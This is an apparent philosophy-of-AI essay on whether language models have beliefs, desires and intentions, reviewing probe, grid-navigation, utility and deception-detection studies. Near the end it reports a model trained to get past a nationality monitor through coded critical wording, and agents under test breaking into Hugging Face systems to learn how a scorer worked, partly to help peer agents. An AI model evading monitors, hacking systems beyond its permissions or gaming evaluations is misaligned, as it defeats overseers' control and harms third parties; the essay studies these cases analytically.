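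Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't genuinely believe the prompted facts, and that the facts' distinct internal representations indicate that it "knows" they are false. The behavioural evidence is fairly persuasive for cakes, since the model returns under pressure to what it learned in training. The internal evidence is weaker, because the standard probe labelled the same facts true. They also acknowledge that being able to distinguish a false implanted fact from a true one does not show that the model disbelieves it. They found that an adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected how they were written.

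The challenges aren't a pure test of belief either. A model that is told in its prompt that its training included something false has received evidence, and a reasonable believer would become less confident. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a person believes something only if she is able to give it up in response to strong counter-evidence. By that standard, a fact that no argument could make the model give up would look less like a belief. The museum assistant's only evidence for six o'clock was the document. It may have believed the document and then changed its mind when the visitor disagreed.

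One result in the study suggests that whether a model believes a claim may not have a single yes-or-no answer. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, hold that people's beliefs can be fragmented in this way, with different information available to a person for different purposes. On that view, the physics problems and the proofreading task each revealed something the model believed.

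In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effect of document training without training the model again for every fact. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag at the start, and then put a new fact in the tag. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They counted a response only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

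Their rule about sources greatly changes the measured rate of belief. In a smaller experiment with 80 new facts, the original model followed the fact in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it do so without mentioning the source. Which figure is the rate of belief depends on whether someone who cites a source can also believe what it says. People usually can, like a tourist who says that according to the guidebook the museum closes at six. Sutradhar and Roger had a good reason for the rule, since they wanted the model to treat the fact as something it already knew. But the rule fits that aim better than it fits the ordinary meaning of "believes".

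They also trained the model with rewards for following the fact without naming its source. This raised some of the scores, but they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. They therefore used the kind of read-out that Anthropic used to find "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's activations, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up inside the model while it answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained models, they were about as weak for a false fact in the tag as for a true one. When a user pushed back, however, the trained models still gave up their facts more readily than models trained on documents about one fact. The read-out gives no sign that the trained models took the facts to be false, but this is compatible with having no opinion as well as with belief.

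### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot in any case distinguish belief from acceptance. Michael Bratman used "acceptance" in 1992 for treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted while she prepares his defence, and yet refuse to lend him money. Their argument has roughly four steps:

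1. Beliefs and acceptances both affect what a system does, both occur across many subjects, and both have to be somewhat coherent.
2. They differ in that beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes.
3. A probe that sorts statements into true and false does not test for either difference.
4. Therefore, to find out which of the two a system has, researchers must vary the context, the evidence and the stakes and observe what it does.

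The first step shows that an acceptance could satisfy most or all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. In Lewis's terms, their theory contains too little to distinguish belief from acceptance, and the second step adds what is missing. People who think that beliefs are fragmented would dispute the addition, because they expect beliefs, like acceptances, to vary with context. They could still agree that raising the stakes alone should not change what a person believes.

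The standard probe in the study by Slocum and colleagues supports the third step. It scored prompted facts, which models used and then often gave up, about the same as facts from document training, which models mostly kept. But the argument shows only that one reading in one context is not enough. A researcher could apply the same probe before and after raising the stakes or giving the model new evidence, and see whether the score changes. Friedman and Duede say that someone would first have to work out what data such a probe needs, but this is a practical difficulty rather than a reason it could not work.

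Friedman and Duede's stronger claim is that researchers should study behaviour first. They support it with an example from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and researchers had studied their brains by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers had to watch fish catch prey before they realised that signals from prey affect only a small part of the field. When they applied similarly localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that researchers looking for beliefs in a network similarly need to know what the model does in many kinds of conversation before they can tell what to look for.

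Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs is instability, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. An interpretationist can reply that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that there may be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that says things it doesn't believe. The museum assistant's "five" fits both replies. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the representationalist better placed, because behavioural evidence about models is more limited than it is about people, while researchers have "perfect internal access" to models.

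This access is less of an advantage than it sounds, because researchers who can read every activation still have to work out which activations are beliefs, and on representationalism this depends on what the activations do. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this when they ask whether representations that do not guide behaviour stably across prompts can count as beliefs. The claim that behaviour is scarce has also become less convincing. Smolin and Wilder collected thousands of answers from each model and could restart a conversation from the same point as often as they liked, which nobody can do with a person.

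Internal evidence is most valuable when training has shaped the behaviour that researchers would otherwise rely on. Sutradhar and Roger had rewarded their model for not mentioning the tag, so they could expect it to stay silent about the tag whether or not it believed the fact, and its silence was hardly evidence of belief. The rewards did not depend on the read-out of words such as "false", so the read-out could still have counted against belief. If someone trained a model to suppress those words in its activations, the read-out would lose its value in the same way.

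Friedman and Duede are right that researchers need behaviour in varied contexts to establish which internal state plays the role of belief. But behaviour doesn't always carry more weight than that state afterwards. Once a researcher has shown that the state changes with evidence, stays the same when only the stakes change, and affects a wide range of answers, she can use it to check behaviour she has reason to distrust.

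The technician could begin with copies of the disputed conversation. In one, she says that a visitor who arrives after closing will miss the last day of an exhibition, and asks when to come. In another, she describes a photograph of the sign on the museum's door, which gives the closing time as six. If the assistant accepted "five" only to keep the visitor happy, it should become more careful when a mistake would matter more, even without new evidence. If it believed "five", the higher stakes alone should have little effect on the closing time it relies on, but the sign should change its answer. She could then look for a state in its activations that changes in the same circumstances. Her present probe scores high for both times, so it has given her no reason to think it detects such a state.

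## What "the model wants it" asserts under each method

The technician's test with the last day of the exhibition works only if the assistant cares whether the visitor gets good advice. If the higher stakes don't change its answer, it may believe that the museum closes at five, or it may believe that the museum closes at six and not mind misinforming the visitor. Researchers who ask what a model wants have the same problem in reverse, because they can infer what an agent wants from its actions only if they know what it believes.

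Suppose that a driver comes to a fork and turns left. Two explanations predict this equally well:

- She believes that the left road goes to the airport, and she wants to catch her flight.
- She believes that the right road goes to the airport, and she wants to miss her flight.

Let p be her degree of belief that the airport is on the left, so that 1 − p is her degree of belief that it is on the right. Let u be the value to her of getting there, which is negative if she would rather not. Turning left is worth p · u to her and turning right is worth (1 − p) · u, so the advantage of turning left is

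p · u − (1 − p) · u = (2p − 1) · u

The advantage is 0.8 both when p = 0.9 and u = 1 and when p = 0.1 and u = −1. Even an observer who could measure how strongly she prefers the left road would learn only the product, not which of these two opposite beliefs she holds.

Donald Davidson's answer, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), was that an interpreter has to assume a stranger's beliefs are largely true, or she could never begin to work out what the stranger means. If the road signs are clear, the driver probably knows where the airport is, and so she wants to go there. To measure beliefs and desires more exactly, Davidson borrowed a method from Frank Ramsey. Suppose the driver prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't care whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. If p is her degree of belief in heads, then 2p − 1, multiplied by the difference in value between tea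 and coffee, must be 0. The difference isn't 0, so p must be one half. The interpreter has found one of the driver's beliefs without knowing how much the driver likes tea, and can now use the coin to measure her other desires. The interpreter still has to assume that the driver understands the offers and believes them.

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett recommended working out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have, given its situation and needs, and then predicting that it will act on them. He thought that if two combinations of belief and desire kept predicting everything equally well, there would be no further fact about which was correct.

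Both answers are harder to apply to a language model than to a driver. An interpreter has a fair idea of what people need, and so of what they ought to want. But it isn't obvious what a model ought to want after developers have trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of.

Researchers also can't avoid the problem by looking for desires first, because philosophers usually define desire in terms of belief, as Stalnaker does. Friedman and Duede discuss two more definitions of this kind. They draw one from work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, and it closely resembles Stalnaker's. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply the other to language models. It lists eight features of desire and requires a system to have enough of them. The first feature is a disposition to do whatever the system believes is likely to bring about the desired thing, and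 another is a disposition to believe that the desired thing is good.

### Judging moves by the model's own map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to solve the problem by reading the model's beliefs off its activations. They had gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also studied, move through square grids towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 cells across and ranged from open floor to mazes. They showed the model the whole grid, with one symbol for each cell, told it to take as few steps as possible, and asked for a single move. The model chose a move on a shortest path, as determined by a search algorithm, 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

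A wrong move has at least three possible explanations: the model was not trying to reach the goal, it was wrong about the grid, or it could not find the path. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid, but gpt-oss-20b then walked into walls and towards known dead ends. They left that version for later work because it was hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or goal-directedness.

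To find out how the model represented the grid, they trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of one cell, the probe classified the cell as a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. Applying it to every cell produced what they call a cognitive map. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. The nonlinear probe usually found the goal but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal, so its map was blurred. On average, the cell it rated most likely to be the goal was less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids, and the same was true for the model's own position.

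Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the linear probe could hardly have succeeded, because of how it received the coordinates. Its score for "this cell is the goal" has the form

w · h + v₁x + v₂y + b

where h is the list of activations, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and the other letters stand for constants that the probe learns. The activations add the same amount to the score of every cell in a grid, so they can't raise it for the goal's cell in particular. A network could store the goal's row and column in the simplest linear way and this probe would still miss them, as happened with disc colour in Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the distance to the goal, which requires no coordinates. There the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one, accounting for 42% of the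 variation compared with 40% before the model reasoned.

They then computed the shortest paths on the map decoded by the nonlinear probe and checked the model's moves against them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures can come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

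| Grid size | Moves that are right on the true grid | Moves that are right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

If the model acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. It predicts them worse at every grid size, although the difference is tiny on the largest grids. When Arghal and colleagues sorted the grids by how many walls they had, the map did better at only one density out of six. They also report the opposite comparison, in which 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid at size 7, and 61.1% at size 15. Someone could therefore use the same argument, with higher numbers, to claim that the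 model acts on the true grid.

Some wrong moves would look right even on a map unrelated to the model's beliefs. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so about half of all moves would look right on a map with the goal in a random place. The share would be lower in a maze without loops, where only one move is ever right. The decoded map is usually close to the true grid, so fewer wrong moves would look right on it by chance. On grids with few walls, 88.4% of wrong moves were right on the decoded map, which is hard to put down to chance, but in the mazes only 37.4% were. A fair baseline would be the share of wrong moves that become right when the goal and the model's position on the true grid are shifted in random directions, by about as much as the probe is usually wrong. Arghal and colleagues don't report one.

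The probe may also have picked up the model's next move rather than its representation of the grid. In a separate experiment, a decoder correctly predicted the next move from activations at the same point in the prompt 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The goal usually lies in the direction the model is about to move, so a flexible probe could learn to place it there. When the model was about to make a mistake, the probe would then tend to put the goal on the wrong side, making the mistake look reasonable.

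Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map accounts for fewer of the moves than the true grid because they reduced a blurred picture to one cell for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But if a move counts whenever it suits one of the candidates, adding candidates can only raise the number of moves accounted for. They would need to show that the same number of random candidates near the true positions accounts for fewer moves.

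Internal interventions could show more directly whether the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the model and called for different moves, then replaced activations from one grid with activations from the other. Replacing them at a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 runs, even at the tokens where the probe had read the map. Replacing them at all layers did change it, but only at the grid symbols or at the token just before the answer. The first is close to showing the model a different grid and the second to giving it a different answer, so neither shows that the model uses the map the probe decodes. The model may not need that map, since it can draw on the full grid in its prompt while it reasons.

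So the evidence that the model was trying to reach the goal still comes mostly from its behaviour on the true grid, where most of its moves were right. That behaviour doesn't settle what the model wanted. It might have wanted to be at the goal, to follow the instructions, or to produce whatever answer had earned approval in training. Any of these wants would lead to the same moves as long as the prompt asks the model to go to the goal.

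### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues also gave the model a key that it had no use for. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

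The model may have wanted the key, or it may have falsely believed that it needed the key to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress the association. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door. A model that failed to notice that there was no door would fetch the key because it wanted to reach the goal, so its mistake would be a false belief.

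The 67.3% is also less striking than it looks, because a model choosing between the two paths at random would pick up the key half the time. Arghal and colleagues ran matching grids without a key but don't report how often the model took the same path in those.

Small changes to the prompt could distinguish the two explanations. If the model stopped making detours once the prompt stated that the grid had no doors, its desire to reach the goal would be enough to explain them. If it kept making detours, and also made them for coins and jewels, there would be some reason to attribute to it a desire for such objects, or at least a habit of collecting them.

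### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Instead of watching a model act, researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes described in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 such outcomes, for example that "you" receive a pet parrot or that AIs gain the legal right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and used both orders. They then fitted two numbers to each outcome x, a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y came as close as possible to

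Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if x is ahead of y by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A model might have preferred the parrot to a car, the car to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot, in which case no assignment of utilities would predict all three choices. But in the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed such a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

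A fitted utility still combines belief with desire, because what a model chooses depends on what it thinks each outcome would lead to. Mazeika and colleagues found this themselves. In the more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was. In general, what they measure is closer to

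U(x) = Σ Pr(w | x) · u(w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out if x happened, Pr(w | x) is the model's degree of belief in each, and u(w) is how much it values each. Two models that valued everything alike but disagreed about the effects of letting AIs own property would get different scores for it.

The study's best-known results concern human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives,

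U(N) = a · ln N + b

and used it to work out how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. By this measure, GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

An exchange rate of ten between nationalities can come from a weak preference. Suppose two countries have the same slope, a = 0.1, and their values of b differ by 0.23. The exchange rate is then e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one life from the favoured country over one from the other only 59% of the time. It would choose ten lives over one from the same country just as often. The model barely distinguishes between the countries, and its exchange rate is extreme because it also barely distinguishes between one life and ten. With a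 slope of 1, the same gap in b would give an exchange rate of about 1.26. Telling whether a model is biased or merely insensitive to numbers therefore requires the slope as well as the exchange rate.

### Unstable answers

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, it is indifferent between the two outcomes. Critics of such studies often take this pattern as a sign that a model's answers are too unstable to express preferences. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore average the answers over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Averaging made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices, which they count as strong evidence that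 models use the letter to express indifference.

The example does show that the answers depend on the outcomes as well as the letters. But it fits another explanation just as well. Suppose that the model leans towards the letter A by an amount c and prefers the car to the money by an amount d, which is negative if it prefers the money. It then picks "A" in both orders whenever

−c < d < c

So "always A" shows only that the preference is weaker than the habit. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer A in both orders. Under either explanation, averaging over the two orders cancels the habit and so should improve the predictions. Which explanation is right matters for measuring small differences, such as those between the countries in the example above, because a strong enough habit would hide them.

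Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of the questions, and put some of them after long stretches of unrelated computer code. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, which is good evidence that these models ranked the outcomes fairly consistently. But even with a high correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes, many pairs with similar utilities could still switch order.

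A model can rank options consistently without desiring the ones it ranks higher. For example, a model that always picked the option with the more pleasant wording would have perfectly transitive preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations, and in the larger models the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. But they trained the probes on the same choices, so a probe would succeed whether those choices came from desires or from a tendency to pick pleasant wording.

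It is also unclear whose desires the utilities describe. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers in the same way. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. One set of weights can therefore produce many sets of utilities. It seems reasonable to attribute the answers the model gives without a persona to the assistant its developers trained it to be, but those answers may reveal no more about the underlying model than the ones it gives as Sanders.

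Finally, Stalnaker's definition requires a disposition to bring about what one desires, and choosing a letter doesn't bring about the outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing for this disposition by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there were many paintings to choose from, but the choice was hypothetical. It would be more informative to give a model a task in which it could bring about one of the outcomes by performing less well, and see whether it did.

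The methods therefore give different conditions for "the model wants x", and each takes something for granted about belief.

| Method | "The model wants x" is true if | What the researcher assumes about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing moves with the shortest path | its moves tend to bring x about | it believes that the grid is as the prompt shows it |
| Comparing moves with a decoded map | its moves would tend to bring x about if the map were right | the probe reads the map that the model acts on |
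| Inverse reinforcement learning, as Okcu and colleagues used it | the values that best predict its moves are high for x | it knows what each move does |
| Forced choices | x has a higher fitted utility than the alternatives | it understands x, and expects the same consequences, as the researcher does |

A model could satisfy one of these conditions but not another. For example, it might always choose "you find a key" over "you find nothing" in a questionnaire but never take a detour to get a key in the grid.

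### Intentions

An intention is more than a desire. A person can want both to go out this evening and to stay at home, but she can't sensibly intend both. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions involve commitment. Once someone has formed an intention, she normally stops deliberating, resists reopening the question, and fits her other plans around it.

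The philosopher Iwan Williams has used this account to ask whether language models have intentions. As Friedman and Duede describe his argument, he looks for an internal state that has five properties:

- It has the function of making the world fit its content.
- It can concern something well in the future.
- Its content can be abstract, so that there is more than one way to carry it out.
- It involves commitment.
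- It takes part in wider planning.

One of his candidates comes from Anthropic's research tracing how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. Some features in the model's activations represent a word that could end the second line, such as "hat", and affect the words the model writes before it. A second candidate is the function vector, which researchers compute by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads as a model works through examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites. Adding this vector to the activations can make a model do the task without the examples.

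Williams thinks that both candidate states can have abstract content and plausibly have the function of bringing something about. There is evidence that they can concern text at least ten tokens ahead. He is more doubtful that they involve commitment and planning. Even when the model ends the line with "hat", the alternative "cat" somewhat influences how it writes the rest of the line, whereas one might expect a writer who had settled on "hat" to disregard "cat". Williams concludes that if these states are intentions at all, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

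Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a fallback plan and let it affect how they carry out their first plan. Someone who intends to eat at a popular restaurant may choose one on a street with several others, in case it is full. She really does intend to eat at the popular restaurant, although the others influenced her choice. The model's treatment of "hat" and "cat" might be like this.

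This reply shows that the model could intend to write "hat" despite the influence of "cat", but not that it does. Both words would also influence the line if they merely competed and the model was committed to neither. Bratman's account suggests how to tell the difference, because an intention should survive small changes in the appeal of the alternatives. A researcher could strengthen the "cat" feature a little at a time while the model writes the line. If the model is committed to "hat", small increases should have almost no effect until the feature is strong, whereas if the words merely compete, each increase should make "cat" somewhat more likely. Friedman and Duede would presumably also want to see how the model behaves in other kinds of writing, since they hold that no internal state can be identified as an intention in isolation.

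To look for plans in the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict up to ten moves at once from a single set of activations. Before the model reasoned, the best decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the model reasoned, the decoder was better at predicting the next move (66.5% correct) but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the longer route towards the immediate choice.

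Random guessing is easy to beat here because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. Information about later moves is also different from an intention to make them. The prompt for each move appears to have contained only the current grid, so the model chose its second move in a new run, without the activations from the first. Those activations could affect later moves only through the first move. They may have contained a forecast of the route, but they could not have committed the model to a plan the way an intention does.

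### Claims of deception

A claim that a model deceived someone combines a claim about belief with a claim about desire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. A model that strategically deceives a user by telling her that p must therefore meet at least three conditions:

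1. It believes that p is false.
2. It tells her that p because it expects this to make her believe it.
3. It wants her to believe it for the sake of some further outcome.

If a researcher is 80% confident of the first condition, 80% confident of the second given the first, and 80% confident of the third given both, they should be only about 51% confident that the model deceived the user.

The museum's assistant may have believed that the museum closed at six and agreed to five only to placate the visitor. Even then, it fails the second condition, because the visitor already thought the museum closed at five and the assistant was not trying to give him a new belief. It would be fair to call the answer insincere, and perhaps a lie, but it isn't strategic deception by the definition above.

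*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adapts a scale of deception biologists use for animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't do otherwise. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to draw the wrong conclusion and fold. Only the bluff is strategic deception, because it depends on what she thinks her opponent will believe.

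It can be hard to place a case on this scale. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining the same way at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

The paper applies the same reasoning to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model decided on each loan from the summary. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have learned to write critically about some nationalities without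 representing the monitor at all. The paper expects the second explanation to be right, because the training task was so narrow, but says this needs investigation. For example, one could tell the model that the monitor was off. A model hiding its reasons from the monitor would have less reason to avoid mentioning nationality, whereas a model with a learned habit should behave as before.

This matters to anyone building a deception detector, because she needs examples she can confidently label as honest or deceptive. If she trains or tests the detector on learned habits, she won't know whether it would recognise a plan. Some researchers avoid the question of motive by trying to detect only whether a model says something it believes to be false. This removes the second and third conditions but leaves the first, so they still need to know what the model believes, and they can no longer distinguish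 a lie told to gain something from a line spoken in a role.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a related complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, found from video recordings that many of Nim's signs copied what his teacher had just signed.

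A researcher reading a transcript in which a model appears to scheme can make both kinds of mistake. She may see one plan in several unconnected steps, and she may credit the model with an aim that her own prompt suggested. The comparison is a reason to use better controls and clearer hypotheses, but not to think that models can't deceive. With models, researchers can run controls that were impossible with Washoe, such as repeating a conversation hundreds of times with one sentence changed.

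Claims about motive are harder to check when researchers investigate a past event. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the tests' automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They inferred this from the agents' messages to one another and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

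Wijk and colleagues' inference relies on a belief to identify a desire, as Davidson's and Dennett's methods do. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which gave them little reason to steal solutions. Some agents may also have joined the attack for reasons other than its original motive, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents joined partly from a general inclination to help their peers. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

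## Incommensurability: whether claims from different frameworks can be compared at all

To infer what the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted, Wijk and colleagues used the agents' messages and written reasoning. Someone who had recorded the agents' activations might have reached a different conclusion. The two conclusions would conflict only if "wanted" meant the same thing in both.

Philosophers took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Much of the dispute about scientific theories is over whether they too can be compared without a common measure.

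### What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed in 1962

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made incommensurability famous in the same year, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Feyerabend in the essay "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student, when parts of Aristotle's physics made no sense to him. He understood them once he saw that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. Kuhn concluded that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution always talk slightly at cross-purposes.

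Feyerabend's claim was narrower and stricter. He held that a theory's words get their meaning from its principles, so predictions from two incommensurable theories can neither logically contradict nor agree with each other. For example, to an Aristotelian, "The ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the centre of the earth. If both predict that the ball will fall, on Feyerabend's view they are making different predictions in the same words.

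Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, separate three forms of incommensurability in Kuhn's book:

- Semantic: the same word means different things, or refers to different things, in the two frameworks.
- Perceptual: people trained in different frameworks observe different things. Where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, an Aristotelian saw a stone struggling to fall.
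- Methodological: people disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it didn't explain how bodies attract each other, a question his followers later dismissed as unscientific.

Researchers who study language models can mostly set aside the perceptual form of incommensurability, because they all have access to the same record of outputs and activations. The semantic and methodological forms are harder to dismiss.

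### Mass in Newton and Einstein

The standard example of the semantic form is the word "mass". Newton's mechanics includes two principles about it. A body's mass is the same at every speed, and its momentum p is its mass times its velocity:

p = m · v

In Einstein's special relativity, momentum is

p = m₀ · v / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light and m₀ is the rest mass, the mass that someone moving along with the body would measure. A physicist who wants to keep the word "mass" has two options. She can use it for m₀, which is the same at every speed, but then momentum is no longer mass times velocity. Or she can use it for m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), the relativistic mass. Momentum is then mass times velocity, but mass increases with speed. At 80% of the speed of light the square root is 0.6, so the relativistic mass is 1.67 times the rest mass. No quantity in Einstein's theory satisfies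 both of Newton's principles.

Textbooks often present Newton's theory as the special case of Einstein's for low speeds. At the earth's orbital speed, the masses that the two theories assign to a body differ by only about five parts in a billion. Feyerabend objected that only the numbers agree. The statements a physicist derives from relativity at low speeds resemble Newton's, but they are still about Einstein's quantities.

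Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, attributes to both men the view that the two concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. But physicists did compare the theories. A magnetic field bends an electron's path into a circle whose radius is proportional to the electron's momentum. Newton's and Einstein's formulas for momentum give practically the same radius for slow electrons, but at 80% of the speed of light Einstein's gives a radius 1.67 times as large. Experimenters could measure the curvature of the paths without first agreeing on what "mass" means, and their results eventually favoured Einstein.

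According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend meant that incommensurable theories cannot be compared. Feyerabend thought that an incommensurable rival makes a theory easier to test. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which had been known for decades but became evidence against classical thermodynamics only after Einstein explained it by the motion of molecules. Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) defines the term as "incomparability, or limited comparability", which covers both the view Kuhn and Feyerabend defended and the common misreading of it.

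### How Kuhn narrowed the claim

Kuhn spent much of the rest of his life making the idea more precise. He came to think that incommensurability arises in small groups of connected terms that scientists use to sort things into kinds. Within one system of classification, he held, two kinds can't share members unless one includes the other. For example, no dog is also a cat, though every dog is a mammal. A scientific revolution can produce a new system whose kinds partly overlap the old ones.

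Ptolemy, who placed the earth at the centre, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus reversed this. An astronomer couldn't add Copernicus's "planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary, because the sun would then be both a planet and not a planet. He also couldn't state in Ptolemy's vocabulary that the planets orbit the sun, since the sun would have to orbit itself. But both theories predict where Mars will appear on a given night, and anyone can check those predictions against the sky. Kuhn called this kind of translation failure local. He thought the remedy was to learn the other vocabulary as a second language, without expecting to translate it word for word.

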